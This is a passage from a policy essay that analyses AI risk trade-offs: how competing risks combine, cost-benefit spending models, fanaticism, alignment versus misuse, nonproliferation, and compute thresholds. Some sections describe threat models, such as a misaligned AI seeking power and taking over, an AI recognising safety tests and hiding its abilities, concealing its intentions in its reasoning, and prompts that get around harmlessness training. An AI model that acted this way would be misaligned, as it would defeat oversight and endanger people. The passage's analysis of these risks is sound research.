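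Lost freedom may not appear in any budget. A rule that let officials inspect what people ran on their own computers might cost little and delay no medicines. But if the permanent loss of privacy made life 1 per cent worse, the break-even credence would be about 10 per cent. People will disagree about how much worse life would be, but leaving privacy out of the calculation means counting its loss as zero.

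Political capital is the support and attention that a government can draw on to get things done. Suppose that passing Anna's law against a fast takeover uses up enough of it to cut the chance of passing Ben's law against gradual disempowerment from 50 to 25 per cent. If Ben's law would have lowered the total risk by four points, passing Anna's law loses one point of expected risk reduction from Ben's. Unpopular laws also may not last. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that a democratic government could not maintain a policy that cut pensions, medical care and parks for tiny reductions in existential risk. If a later government repealed a law, the law would bring less benefit and cost less, although money already spent would be gone.

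Finally, an action can add risk of its own. If the licensing law raised the chance of another catastrophe by one percentage point, it would reduce the future's expected value by about 1 per cent. Counting this loss along with the law's administration and the delayed benefits raises the break-even credence to about 15 per cent, some 150 times the figure when only money is counted.

### How pathways affect one another

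Because an action can change more than one risk, its effect on the chance of surviving all of them matters more than its effect on its target. Suppose the risks are 10 per cent from a fast takeover, 5 per cent from armed AI rivalry and 10 per cent from gradual disempowerment, and that they are independent. The chance of surviving all three is:

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 76.95%

Halving the risk of a fast takeover raises this to 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 81.2 per cent. The gain is 4.3 percentage points rather than 5 because some of the futures that avoid a fast takeover as a result still end in one of the other catastrophes.

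If the same action also doubles the risk from armed rivalry, perhaps because it holds back careful countries but not their enemies, the chance of survival becomes 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90, or 76.95 per cent. This erases the whole gain, and people have still paid for the action. Even a rise in the rivalry risk from 5 to 7 per cent would reduce the gain from 4.3 points to 2.6. A supporter could truthfully say that the action halved one of the two largest risks even if it had barely made anyone safer.

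Independent risks that an action leaves alone do not change its break-even credence, because they reduce its benefits and drawbacks in the same proportion. This need not hold for correlated risks. At one extreme, all the catastrophes might threaten the same tenth of possible futures, such as those with uncontrolled competition between developers. Survival would then be 90 per cent, and halving the risk of a fast takeover would achieve nothing by itself if gradual disempowerment still caused a catastrophe in those futures. Halving the probability of the shared cause would raise survival to 95 per cent.

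At the other extreme, no two of the catastrophes could occur in the same future, so survival would be 75 per cent and halving the risk of a fast takeover would raise it by the full 5 points. Fast takeover and gradual disempowerment may partly exclude each other, since the first requires AI to improve within weeks or months and the second usually takes years. Shulman and Thornley think that plausible correlations between AI disasters, engineered pandemics and nuclear war would not reduce the total risk much. But correlation can determine whether a law aimed at a single pathway achieves anything.

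When the chances of surviving several catastrophes multiply, it can be best to concentrate on the worst one. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives an example in which people have a 4 per cent chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40 per cent chance of surviving another. Raising the 4 per cent to 9 does more good than raising the 40 per cent to 80, because the chance of surviving both is then 3.6 per cent (9 per cent of 40) instead of 3.2 per cent (4 per cent of 80).

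Elga and colleagues asked Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million among three projects, each reducing a different existential risk. The 783 people who completed the first experiment and passed an attention check spread the money too evenly. They gave more to projects where money would do more, as they should have, but too little to the risks people were least likely to survive.

With risks of 5 or 10 per cent, this mistake would matter little. In the example above, cutting the fast-takeover risk by one point adds 0.86 points to overall survival, and cutting the rivalry risk by one point adds 0.81. The mistake matters a great deal to someone who thinks a fast takeover is almost certain. If people had only a 4 per cent chance of surviving one, cutting that risk by one point would add more than twenty times as much to overall survival as cutting the risk of gradual disempowerment by one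 point. Such pessimism is a good reason to neglect every other pathway, but people who don't share it have no reason to adopt the same priorities.

Paying for one very large programme also affects whether another is worth its cost. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) describe two disasters that would each halve people's future consumption. Averting either one would be worth up to 40 per cent of consumption and would cost 35 per cent, so an analyst who studied them separately would approve both programmes. But after paying for one, people are poorer and feel the next sacrifice more, so the best choice is to avert just one. A finance ministry can safely consider small AI programmes one by one, but it would have to compare large ones together.

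### How much money to spend

Jones applies ordinary cost-benefit analysis to AI. American agencies usually value a life at about $10 million when they decide on safety rules. They derive such figures from how much people will pay to slightly reduce their risk of death, or how much extra they demand in wages to accept a slightly higher one. On that basis, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. If the danger will come within ten to twenty years, spending 5 to 10 per cent of output each year to eliminate it could be worthwhile.

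Jones compares this with COVID-19. The United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of its output, mostly through reduced economic activity, in response to a disease that, by Jones's estimate, killed about 0.3 per cent of those at risk. The comparison shows that people have accepted losses of this size to avoid deaths, though Jones doesn't claim that the amount was right.

The full model has a person divide income between consumption and *mitigation*, meaning spending that reduces the risk. Extinction can happen once, at the end of a period. The chance of it after spending x is:

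δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. Because of the exponential term, each additional dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before.

In the central case, Jones assumes a 1 per cent risk that comes after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of it. Jones values a person's remaining life at about 180 years of consumption and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8 per cent of output every year, which would reduce the risk to 0.67 per cent.

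Changing one assumption at a time gives spending of 8.3 per cent of output if the initial risk is 0.5 per cent, 5.9 per cent if money can remove only a fifth of the risk, and 29.5 per cent if Jones adds one future generation as large as the present population. Jones also ran 10 million simulations, varying the initial risk from 0 to 2 per cent along with other assumptions. Average spending was 8.1 per cent of output. It was at least 1 per cent in about two thirds of the runs and zero in a third, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

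However, these results don't fit Jones's own value of life. Spending 15.8 per cent of output for ten years would cost each American about $134,000, using Jones's figure of $85,000 for annual output per head. It would lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. Jones seems to compare a share of ten years' income with a value of life stated in single years of consumption, which overstates the benefit of mitigation relative to its cost by a factor of ten.

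With both sides in the same units, the best level of spending in the central case is zero, and it stays there until the initial risk reaches about 2.4 per cent. At an initial risk of 5 per cent, the best level is about 8 per cent of output a year. In a survey that Jones cites, AI researchers' median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. Someone who accepts those estimates can still agree with Jones that very large spending is justified, but someone who thinks the risk is 1 per cent needs a more effective way to spend the money.

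A simpler test, which doesn't need the model, compares the cost per person with the value of the reduction in their risk of death. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) puts 1 per cent of American output at more than $310 billion a year. Spending that much every year for ten years would cost about $8,500 a person. If a life is valued at $10 million, this is worthwhile when it lowers each person's risk of death by at least 0.085 percentage points. A programme that would lower the risk by 10 percentage points if its threat model were real is therefore worthwhile if the probability that the threat model is real is at least about 0.9 per cent. For a programme that would lower the risk by 1 percentage point, that probability must be at least 8.5 per cent.

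Shulman and Thornley conclude that the spending is justified, assuming a smaller budget and a larger effect per dollar. They estimate that $400 billion over a decade would pay for American measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, and would lower the risk of a catastrophe that killed at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Using a low value of life and heavy discounting, they value the reduced risk to American lives at $646 billion. Most of the budget goes to pandemics and only up to $10 billion to AI safety and governance, so the total is weak evidence about AI spending alone. The estimated risk reduction is also a judgement, which they defend as conservative.

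Growiec and Prettner give much higher figures. Their planner would pay at least 10 per cent of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 1 per cent chance of immediate extinction and a further 1 per cent chance fifty years later. But this assumes the payment eliminates both risks, which no available intervention can guarantee. The figure is therefore an upper limit on what protection could be worth, and a budget also depends on how much the money would reduce the risk.

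All these calculations count the cost of protection mainly in money and leave out any risk the spending might add. None of them would apply to a government-funded laboratory that was meant to study safety but also sped up dangerous AI. They support well-chosen spending more strongly than they support bans or arms races.

### The objection from tiny probabilities

Some people object that this reasoning proves too much, because extinction would be such an enormous loss that even a minute chance of it might seem to justify any sacrifice. The break-even formula can produce this result. If the whole future is worth a million times as much as the rest of the lives of everyone now living, then sacrificing all that those people have left would lose only a millionth of the future's value. With r at 20 per cent and d at 10 points, a credence of one in 100,000 would be enough to justify that sacrifice.

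Philosophers call the general view *fanaticism*. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, defines it partly as the claim that, for any bad outcome, there is a disaster so extreme that even a tiny probability of it would be worse. Rejecting fanaticism has drawbacks, because Beckstead and Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021) that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects must have at least one of three unattractive features. It may recommend giving up a sure thing, however good, for a tiny chance of something enormously better. It may permit passing up an arbitrarily large gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk. Or it may allow A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

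Ignoring small probabilities doesn't work either. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, observes that most reasons for dismissing efforts to protect the long-term future would also be reasons not to wear a seatbelt, vote or build safer nuclear reactors. Kokotajlo still thinks it naive to prioritize preventing extinction over everything else when the chance of success is one in a quadrillion.

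Physicists had a similar dispute about whether a new particle collider might destroy the Earth. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Adrian Kent considers an upper bound of 2 in 100 million on the probability of disaster. For one person, this is comparable to an American's yearly risk of dying in a shark attack. Multiplied by a world population of 6 billion, it gives 120 expected deaths. The leader of the panel that had assessed the collider's safety thought this multiplication "absurd". Kent replied that for anyone averse to risk, the gamble is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain.

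Kent's multiplication is reasonable, but it justifies only a limited amount of spending. At $10 million a life, 120 deaths would justify spending up to $1.2 billion to remove the risk, which is a lot for a safety review.

The same limit applies to AI as long as a government counts only the people now alive. Eliminating a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is worth $10 to each American, or $3.3 billion for the country, while eliminating a one-in-a-trillion chance is worth about $3,300 in total. Shulman and Thornley recommend this approach to governments because an argument from all future generations "overshoots" by demanding extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more protection than governments now provide, and would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a policy based on the far future.

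This doesn't answer someone who gives future generations full weight. For them, money and inconvenience are negligible compared with the future, but added risk isn't. An action that raises another existential risk by one percentage point lowers the future's expected value by about 1 per cent. If the action also lowers the target risk by ten points when the threat model is real, it is worth taking only if the threat model is at least about 10 per cent likely to be real, however many people the future holds. Drastic actions, such as starting a war to stop an AI project, are likely to add risks of that kind. So the more someone values the far future, the more carefully they should check an action for side effects.

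Nassim Taleb and co-authors reject this sort of weighing from the opposite direction. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020), their paper on pandemics, they argue that cost-benefit analysis is a mistake wherever ruin is possible, as it would be in Russian roulette. A player who keeps accepting a small chance of death will eventually die, and no winnings can make up for that. They want societies to stop such dangers at the start.

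That advice is good when one option is safe and another risks ruin. It is also a reminder that r should include every repeated exposure to the danger, since a 1 per cent risk each year becomes a 63 per cent risk over a century. But it doesn't help a government decide whether to halve the risk of a fast takeover if doing so would double the risk from armed rivalry, because either could ruin humanity. A government that refused to make trade-offs would still have to choose, and would still need to estimate which option left the better chance of survival.

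## When lowering one risk raises another

Governments faced trade-offs between risks long before anyone asked them to regulate AI. An action meant to lower one risk (the *target risk*) can raise another (the *countervailing risk*). *Risk vs. Risk* (Graham and Wiener, 1995) collects cases of this from American health and environmental policy. *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener, 1998) gives the example of early car airbags. In the United States, driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 people, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. Overall, airbags saved far more people than they killed, but most of the people they saved were adults and most of those they killed were children.

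A less powerful airbag would kill fewer children but also save fewer adults. An airbag that killed fewer children and saved more adults would be *risk-superior*, Graham and Wiener's term for a change that lowers several risks together. Surgery improved in this way in the 1860s, when Joseph Lister developed antiseptics. In one hospital that Lister studied, the death rate from infection after amputations fell from 45 to 15 per cent. The antiseptics also damaged patients' tissue, and surgeons later reduced that harm by sterilising their tools with heat before operating. Risk-superior methods take time and money to find, and they usually bring new trade-offs.

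Wiener warns against deliberately overestimating a target risk to be safe. A doctor who assumed the worst about every patient would injure more people by prescribing stronger treatments. Similarly, a government that exaggerated the risk of a fast takeover could accept too much danger from armed AI rivalry. But people can exaggerate countervailing risks too. For example, cleaning up a toxic site is dangerous for the workers, but they might otherwise have taken another dangerous job, so only the difference in risk between the two jobs counts against the cleanup.

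An action that reduces one AI risk may have no effect on another, make it worse, or change it in an unknown direction. Screening orders for synthetic DNA makes it harder to build a pathogen but doesn't help workers who lose their jobs to AI. Screening is still worthwhile if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. By contrast, an AI that obeys every order is less likely to seize control for itself but more useful to someone plotting a coup.

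Treating an unknown side effect as zero ignores the value of finding out its direction. Suppose a policy would lower its target risk by 1 percentage point and is equally likely to raise or lower a second risk by 3 points. Adopting it at once would reduce total risk by 1 point on average, because the possible effects on the second risk cancel out. A government that found out the direction first would adopt the policy only if it lowered both risks. That would happen half the time and reduce total risk by 4 points, for an average reduction of 2. Finding out first would therefore double the policy's expected benefit, provided the delay did no harm.

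### Alignment and misuse

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) examines the conflict between preventing a takeover by a superintelligent AI and preventing people from misusing it. If the AI's goals differ from its designers', it will probably seek power, because power helps with almost any goal, and it could then take control from humanity. If its goals match those of the people who control it, those people gain the same power and could set up a dictatorship. Misuse on this scale depends on alignment, since an AI with other goals would not reliably carry out its owner's plans.

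Some philosophers doubt that a misaligned AI would seek so much power. Sharadin argues that extreme power often serves a goal no better than a moderate amount does, and that getting it has drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a sufficiently superior AI could get power with few drawbacks, and that an open-ended goal such as maximising pleasure always benefits from more resources. The AI might still seek power even if it had better ways to reach its goal, just as people look after their health in other ways even though they need water most urgently.

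Another objection is that training may produce habits triggered by particular situations instead of one consistent goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that an AI capable of all intellectual work would almost certainly be able to plan, and that planning would reveal the advantages of power. Even without planning, it could have a habit of seeking power if that had been useful during training. These replies make a takeover credible, which is all the authors claim, but they don't show how likely it is.

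The argument about misuse can't rest on the meaning of "alignment" alone, because the danger to other people depends on whose goals the AI shares. Friederich argues that completely aligned AI by definition tries to do whatever its operators want, but an AI that gave weight to everyone with a moral claim would not serve a narrow group at other people's expense. Alignment can also be *static*, matching people's goals at one time, or *dynamic*, following those goals as they change. Dynamic alignment lets someone direct an AI through a long and changing plan. Static alignment makes such misuse harder but can turn into misalignment when people change their minds. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore treat the conflict as a trade-off that depends on developers' techniques, not a strict dilemma.

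Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback and constitutional AI to make models helpful, honest and harmless. In the first, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In the second, a language model gives the feedback instead. Helpfulness and honesty also make a model more useful to an attacker. Harmlessness training does little to offset this, because users can get around it with carefully worded prompts or remove it with a little further training. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", the paper that introduced the second technique, acknowledges that it makes it easier to train "pernicious systems".

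A third technique, representation engineering, alters a model's internal activity. It can make a model more honest, for example, but it can also make it more dishonest. How many people could misuse each method depends on how many have the access it requires. Anyone who can use a model can try to trick it with a prompt, but retraining requires more access, and representation engineering requires access to the model's internals. Publishing the weights makes all three methods available to everyone.

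All this makes it plausible that alignment techniques help people misuse AI, but it doesn't show how much danger additional alignment research would create. AI that follows instructions is easier to sell, so companies would develop much of this control anyway. As with the cleanup workers, the effect of the research is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Research that repeated what companies were about to do would add little misuse risk, but it would also do little to prevent a takeover.

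A very capable AI with a fixed goal of resisting misuse might succeed, but it would be hard to correct if its developers had specified the goal badly. That mistake would be easier to fix in a corrigible AI, but people could also give such an AI a new and harmful purpose.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't want to abandon alignment, but they recommend putting more effort into methods that could lower one risk without raising the other. One is robustness research, which aims to keep an AI's behaviour stable in unfamiliar situations and when users try to trick it. However, a robust AI with badly chosen goals would stick to those too. Another is AI control, which aims to keep an AI from causing harm even if it is trying to. They also want developers to test for misuse by their own staff and by people who steal a model's weights.

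They expect several government measures to reduce both takeover and misuse risk, including independent risk assessments, clearer liability for harm and steps to weaken the race between developers. But they compare only those two risks, and a measure that looks risk-superior for two threats may not look so when a third is included. For example, slowing only the careful countries could lower both risks but raise the danger from armed AI rivalry.

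### Conflicting aims within alignment research

Alignment researchers also disagree about what they are trying to achieve. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three aims that are all called alignment: making AI carry out its tasks reliably, keeping it from worsening social problems such as discrimination, and preventing it from pursuing goals that could lead to a takeover. People who worry about discrimination or misinformation often have incompetence in mind, such as a model that repeats errors in its training data, while people who fear a takeover worry that AI will pursue the wrong goals very competently.

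Reducing hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up, would help prevent misinformation, but a more accurate AI might also be better at planning against people. *Situational awareness*, an AI's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, might prevent some mistakes but also help a misaligned AI recognise a safety test and hide what it can do. Training a model not to write objectionable things in its visible reasoning may please users but teach the model to conceal its intentions.

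Efforts to prevent gradual disempowerment can lead to a similar conflict. An AI that flatters its users can trap them in false beliefs, and teaching it to disagree with them might protect their judgement. But that would also give the AI's developer more influence over what people believe, and the knowledge the AI needed to correct users might increase its situational awareness.

An action can advance one of the three aims and set back another. Jha and colleagues conclude from this that no single idea of alignment can cover all three, but that doesn't follow. Early airbags saved adults and killed children, yet protecting both is part of making a safe car. A better conclusion is that researchers should say which danger a technique addresses and test its effect on the others. Nobody can yet say how large many of these effects are, and Jha and colleagues suggest measuring how far reducing hallucinations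 increases the abilities an AI would need for deception.

Some interventions, such as filtering harmful material out of training data and independent evaluations, could help against both takeover and social harm. But an evaluation helps only with the danger it tests for. For example, a government worried about discrimination could require an audit and get one that tests only whether the model can copy itself to other computers.

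### Nonproliferation and openness

The conflict becomes much larger when governments decide who may have powerful AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will probably spread through society much as earlier technologies did, and contrast this with the view that it will become an uncontrollable superintelligence. *Nonproliferation* policy limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences, export controls or a ban on open-weight models. This makes sense if the threat is a superintelligence, because governments can watch a handful of developers more easily than thousands.

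Nonproliferation also concentrates power, which is dangerous if the main threat comes from people using AI for their own ends. Open models spread that power and let more people use AI for defence, which can build *resilience*, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. But nobody could withdraw an open model that turned out to be uncontrollable. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should cautiously promote open models for now and be ready to change course.

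"AI as Normal Technology" argues against nonproliferation partly on the grounds that governments could not enforce it for long. Many people know how to build capable models, training costs keep falling, and criminals can ignore a licensing law. Relying on a few models is also risky, because one flaw can expose everyone who uses them, as happened when worms spread through Windows computers in the 2000s. If someone leaked the weights of a restricted model, a society that had relied on keeping them secret would have few other defences.

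Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect developers to build models that nobody can misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster. Email filters and secure browsers can stop the fraud without identifying who wrote the message. To defend against biological attacks, they would restrict dangerous materials and equipment, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI.

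In 2026 they wrote another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, replying to the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action. They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts people because of harm that hasn't happened, burdens people not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Nuclear nonproliferation was enormously expensive, even with the advantage that bombs require enriched uranium. They argue that AI has no equivalent, and that dangerous abilities become widely available within months of first appearing in the most advanced models.

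They also give examples of governments going too far. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a ban on publishing any bomb-making instructions online, but the law that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped with a crime. The United States also restricted software for encryption, which later became the basis of online banking and shopping. Software that finds security flaws on a scale no person could match has been freely available for years and has become one of the main tools for protecting computers.

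Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet gave attackers a temporary advantage and that AI might do the same, putting schools, hospitals and power grids at risk. Resilience also depends on many agencies and organisations working together, which they say the American government does badly. If the government fails to prepare, they expect it to turn to the more drastic restrictions they oppose.

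The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI will start to improve itself within the next two to ten years, and will then become capable enough to overcome the limits Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. This would be a strong objection if true, but it assumes much of the threat model they dispute.

A better reply, which doesn't depend on AI improving itself so quickly, is that prevention is more valuable when harm is irreversible or comes too quickly for a response (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026, *Mapping AI Policy*). Restricting access may be the only option when no good defence exists, as with nuclear weapons. The internet recovered from its early attacks because people could repair the software afterwards, but nobody could bring back the victims of a pathogen that spread before there was a vaccine. Resilience might therefore be enough for most cyberattacks but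 not for a pandemic or a fast takeover. Curl and Rozenshtein still recommend strengthening defences where possible, because restrictions are hard to enforce and can take away useful abilities.

In *Locked Down*, Leicht challenges the claim that restrictions could not last. Advanced AI depends on chips, data centres and huge investments, all of which a government can control. A government with the most capable AI could also use it to monitor everyone else's development.

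If Leicht is right, nonproliferation is easier to enforce than Narayanan and Kapoor think, but the concentration of power they fear is a more serious risk. Leicht says this concentration has already begun in the United States. The government told OpenAI to delay one series of models and temporarily imposed export controls that took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market. It also stopped Anthropic from expanding access to Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity effort. That last restriction was meant to keep a dangerous ability from attackers, but it may also have kept it from people who could have used it for defence.

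Giving defenders early access might be less risky than either immediate release or permanent secrecy. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and even a few months would be valuable if hospitals used them to repair their software. Leicht would also divide oversight among civilian agencies, Congress and independent evaluators, so that intelligence agencies didn't have sole control. These measures could reduce the conflict over cyberattacks, but they would not make it safe to give anyone early access to an AI that might escape control.

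### Safety measures that postpone a failure

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that a safety measure can increase the risk it targets. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk when she is four feet above the ground. The chalk would improve her grip but not prevent the fall, so she would only climb higher before falling. Similarly, AI safety measures might prevent small failures until AI is powerful enough to cause a much larger one.

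Their argument has four premises:

1. AI will have a safety failure, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that people should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. People should not do something that they expect to make things worse.

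One objection is that safety might improve faster than AI becomes dangerous. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety depends on fallible people and devices, and that preventing every failure takes ever greater precision, while powerful AI can do enormous damage without precision. Even if safety and danger grew at the same rate, a brief lapse could be disastrous, and a later lapse would be worse than an earlier one.

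The effect in the third premise is realistic, because safety measures sometimes make it possible to release more powerful AI. According to Leicht, American officials accepted the release of Fable 5 only after Anthropic explained the classifiers that made the model refuse dangerous requests. That doesn't show that the release made things worse, since the classifiers may also prevent serious harm.

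The weakest step is judging a policy by the first failure instead of by all the failures that follow. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Saving the village makes the first successful attack larger, but people should obviously save it if doing so leaves the other attacks unchanged. Cappelen and colleagues accept this, but reply that nobody can be certain with AI that the later disasters will happen anyway.

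They also argue that if safety makes one climb worse, it makes every climb worse. But a climber who falls has to start again from the ground, while AI developers would keep their chips, data and knowledge after a disaster. Their next system could therefore start close to where the last one failed.

The condition for a safety measure to do harm can be written down. Let D₁ be the damage from an early failure and D₂ the damage from a later, larger one. Without the measure, the early failure happens and the later one still follows with probability k, so the expected damage is D₁ + kD₂. With the measure, only the later failure can happen, with probability f, so the expected damage is fD₂. The measure does harm only if:

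f > k + D₁/D₂

If the later catastrophe is far larger than the early disaster, D₁/D₂ is close to zero. The argument then works only if the early disaster would do more to prevent the catastrophe than the safety measure would. Suppose the disaster has a 30 per cent chance of frightening governments into preventing the catastrophe, so k is 70 per cent. A safety measure with a 40 per cent chance of preventing the catastrophe is worth having, because f is 60 per cent, which is lower than k. A measure with only a 10 per cent chance does harm, because f is 90 per cent, which is higher than k.

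Christiano worries that successfully correcting small failures might leave people without a warning, which gives some support to the idea that early disasters are useful. But Cappelen and colleagues call it "somewhat naive" to think that even a severe failure would end AI development for good. If they are right, a smaller failure is unlikely to end it permanently either, and letting one happen might cause early deaths without any benefit.

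The second premise also fails under some threat models. If the first serious failure would be a fast takeover that killed everyone, there would be no smaller failure to choose instead. Postponing the takeover could not make it much worse and would give people more time to prevent it. The argument applies better when AI becomes dangerous gradually and an early failure would be survivable.

Not every safety measure makes an eventual failure worse. In their climbing analogy, Cappelen and colleagues concede that handles fixed to the rock could both help the climber get higher and let her slow her fall. A cap on how powerful AI may become would directly limit the height of the fall, and they mention restrictions on research and hardware as possible consequences of their argument. Their argument counts most strongly against measures that make people willing to release more powerful AI without making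 its eventual failure less likely or less harmful.

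## Restricting computing power

The dispute over nonproliferation was partly about whether governments could enforce limits on AI for long. Most plans to enforce such limits rely on controlling chips. Developers need data, algorithms and computing power to produce a model. People can copy data and algorithms almost for free, but a chip is a physical object that only one customer can own at a time.

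*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why governments can control chips. Training an advanced model takes thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity, so it is hard to hide. Sellers can refuse to supply particular buyers. Officials can measure how much computing a set of chips can do. And a few companies dominate the hardest steps in making chips, so rules for those companies have effects worldwide.

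Sastry and colleagues credit T. Hwang with an early version of the idea in 2018, and the United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Their 2024 paper collected many ways policy could use chips, though they disagreed about which were desirable. They also warned of three weaknesses: algorithms and hardware improve, some small specialised models may be dangerous, and people have strong reasons to evade controls.

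### How the four measures work

A *reporting threshold* requires developers to notify the government, or to take safety precautions, when a training run uses more than a set number of operations. A common estimate of a run's total is six times the number of weights the model uses, times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Sastry and colleagues suggest collecting reports from both cloud providers and developers so that officials can compare them.

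*Export controls* require sellers to get a licence before they ship chips to certain countries or customers. American controls also cover chipmaking equipment, because a country with good enough factories would not need to import chips.

A *chip registry* records who owns each advanced chip and where it is. Location checks test whether those records are true. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would accept inspections, statements by companies, or signals from the chips as checks. A signal can work as a check because nothing travels faster than light. If a server receives a chip's reply within a thousandth of a second of contacting it, the chip must be within 150 kilometres of that server.

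The US semiconductor industry's trade association called such tracking "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says representatives of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, told him, though not in writing, that the company could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

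A *hard cap* forbids training runs above a certain size. Sastry and colleagues describe chips that could enforce a cap because each could exchange data at high speed with only a limited number of others. A large training run spreads its work over thousands of chips that constantly share results, so this limit would make it impractically slow. Another design would require several parties to approve a run before the chips carried it out.

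### SB 1047 and DeepSeek

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the most advanced models to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent disasters. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Critics pointed out that computing gets cheaper, so the bill would eventually cover ordinary models too. An amendment therefore limited the bill to models whose training computation also cost at least $100 million.

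Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, explain that the 10²⁶ threshold was a rough way to identify the generation of models after GPT-4. No research had shown that models became dangerous at that threshold. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

That same month OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It was much better at mathematics and coding than other leading models. A far smaller version, o1-mini, also beat many of them at these tasks, although its training almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Both models performed better when they had more time to think about a question, and a training threshold does not count the computing power they use while thinking.

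DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its open-weight model V3 in December 2024. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* gives it 94.1 points on a combined set of tests, compared with 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. DeepSeek reported that the final training run cost less than $6 million, a figure that drew worldwide attention in January 2025. The bill's cost threshold was more than 16 times as high. DeepSeek's technical details imply that training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a thirtieth of the bill's computing threshold.

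The $6 million figure excluded earlier experiments, so it does not mean that anyone with that much money could have built V3. It is also not obvious that the bill should have covered V3, which only matched the generation that legislators had meant to exempt. The smaller o1 model is stronger evidence against the threshold, because it belonged to the new generation and the bill would still not have covered it.

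The $100 million threshold would now also be a poor guide for the largest AI companies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. That is more than $100 million a day, though much of it would not have gone into training a single model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing. This would have covered o1-mini because OpenAI was a large developer. It would also avoid questions such as whether to count failed training runs or the computing used to generate artificial training data. But a company that spent little could still escape regulation. California combined the two approaches in a 2025 law, SB 53, which kept the 10²⁶ threshold and put its heaviest duties on developers with more than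 $500 million in annual revenue.

### How quickly a fixed limit weakens

A cap on training would have the same problem as a reporting threshold, because developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing power. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates, which imply that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three or four each year. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says the true factor may be ten or more, and that changing doubtful statistical assumptions could alter some estimates nearly tenfold.

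MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest figure, based on the least computing power any model has used to reach each level on a set of tests. A commenter on the post thought 60 was too high and three too low.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until a run one tenth the size can do the same |
|---|---|
| 3 times | about 2 years |
| 10 times | 1 year |
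| 60 times | about 7 months |

To keep models below a fixed level of ability, a government would have to lower its cap at the same rate and so inspect ever smaller data centres. However, the fastest gains come from catching up with existing models, which developers can do by training a new model on a better one's answers. A cap that stopped the leaders would leave the others with fewer good models to copy, so it might delay the first system of a new kind for longer than the table suggests.

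The gap between open-weight and closed models also indicates how long a restriction on leading developers can work. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by about four months on average since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months in cyber abilities, which matter most for some kinds of misuse. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate of four to seven months from the British government's AI institute.

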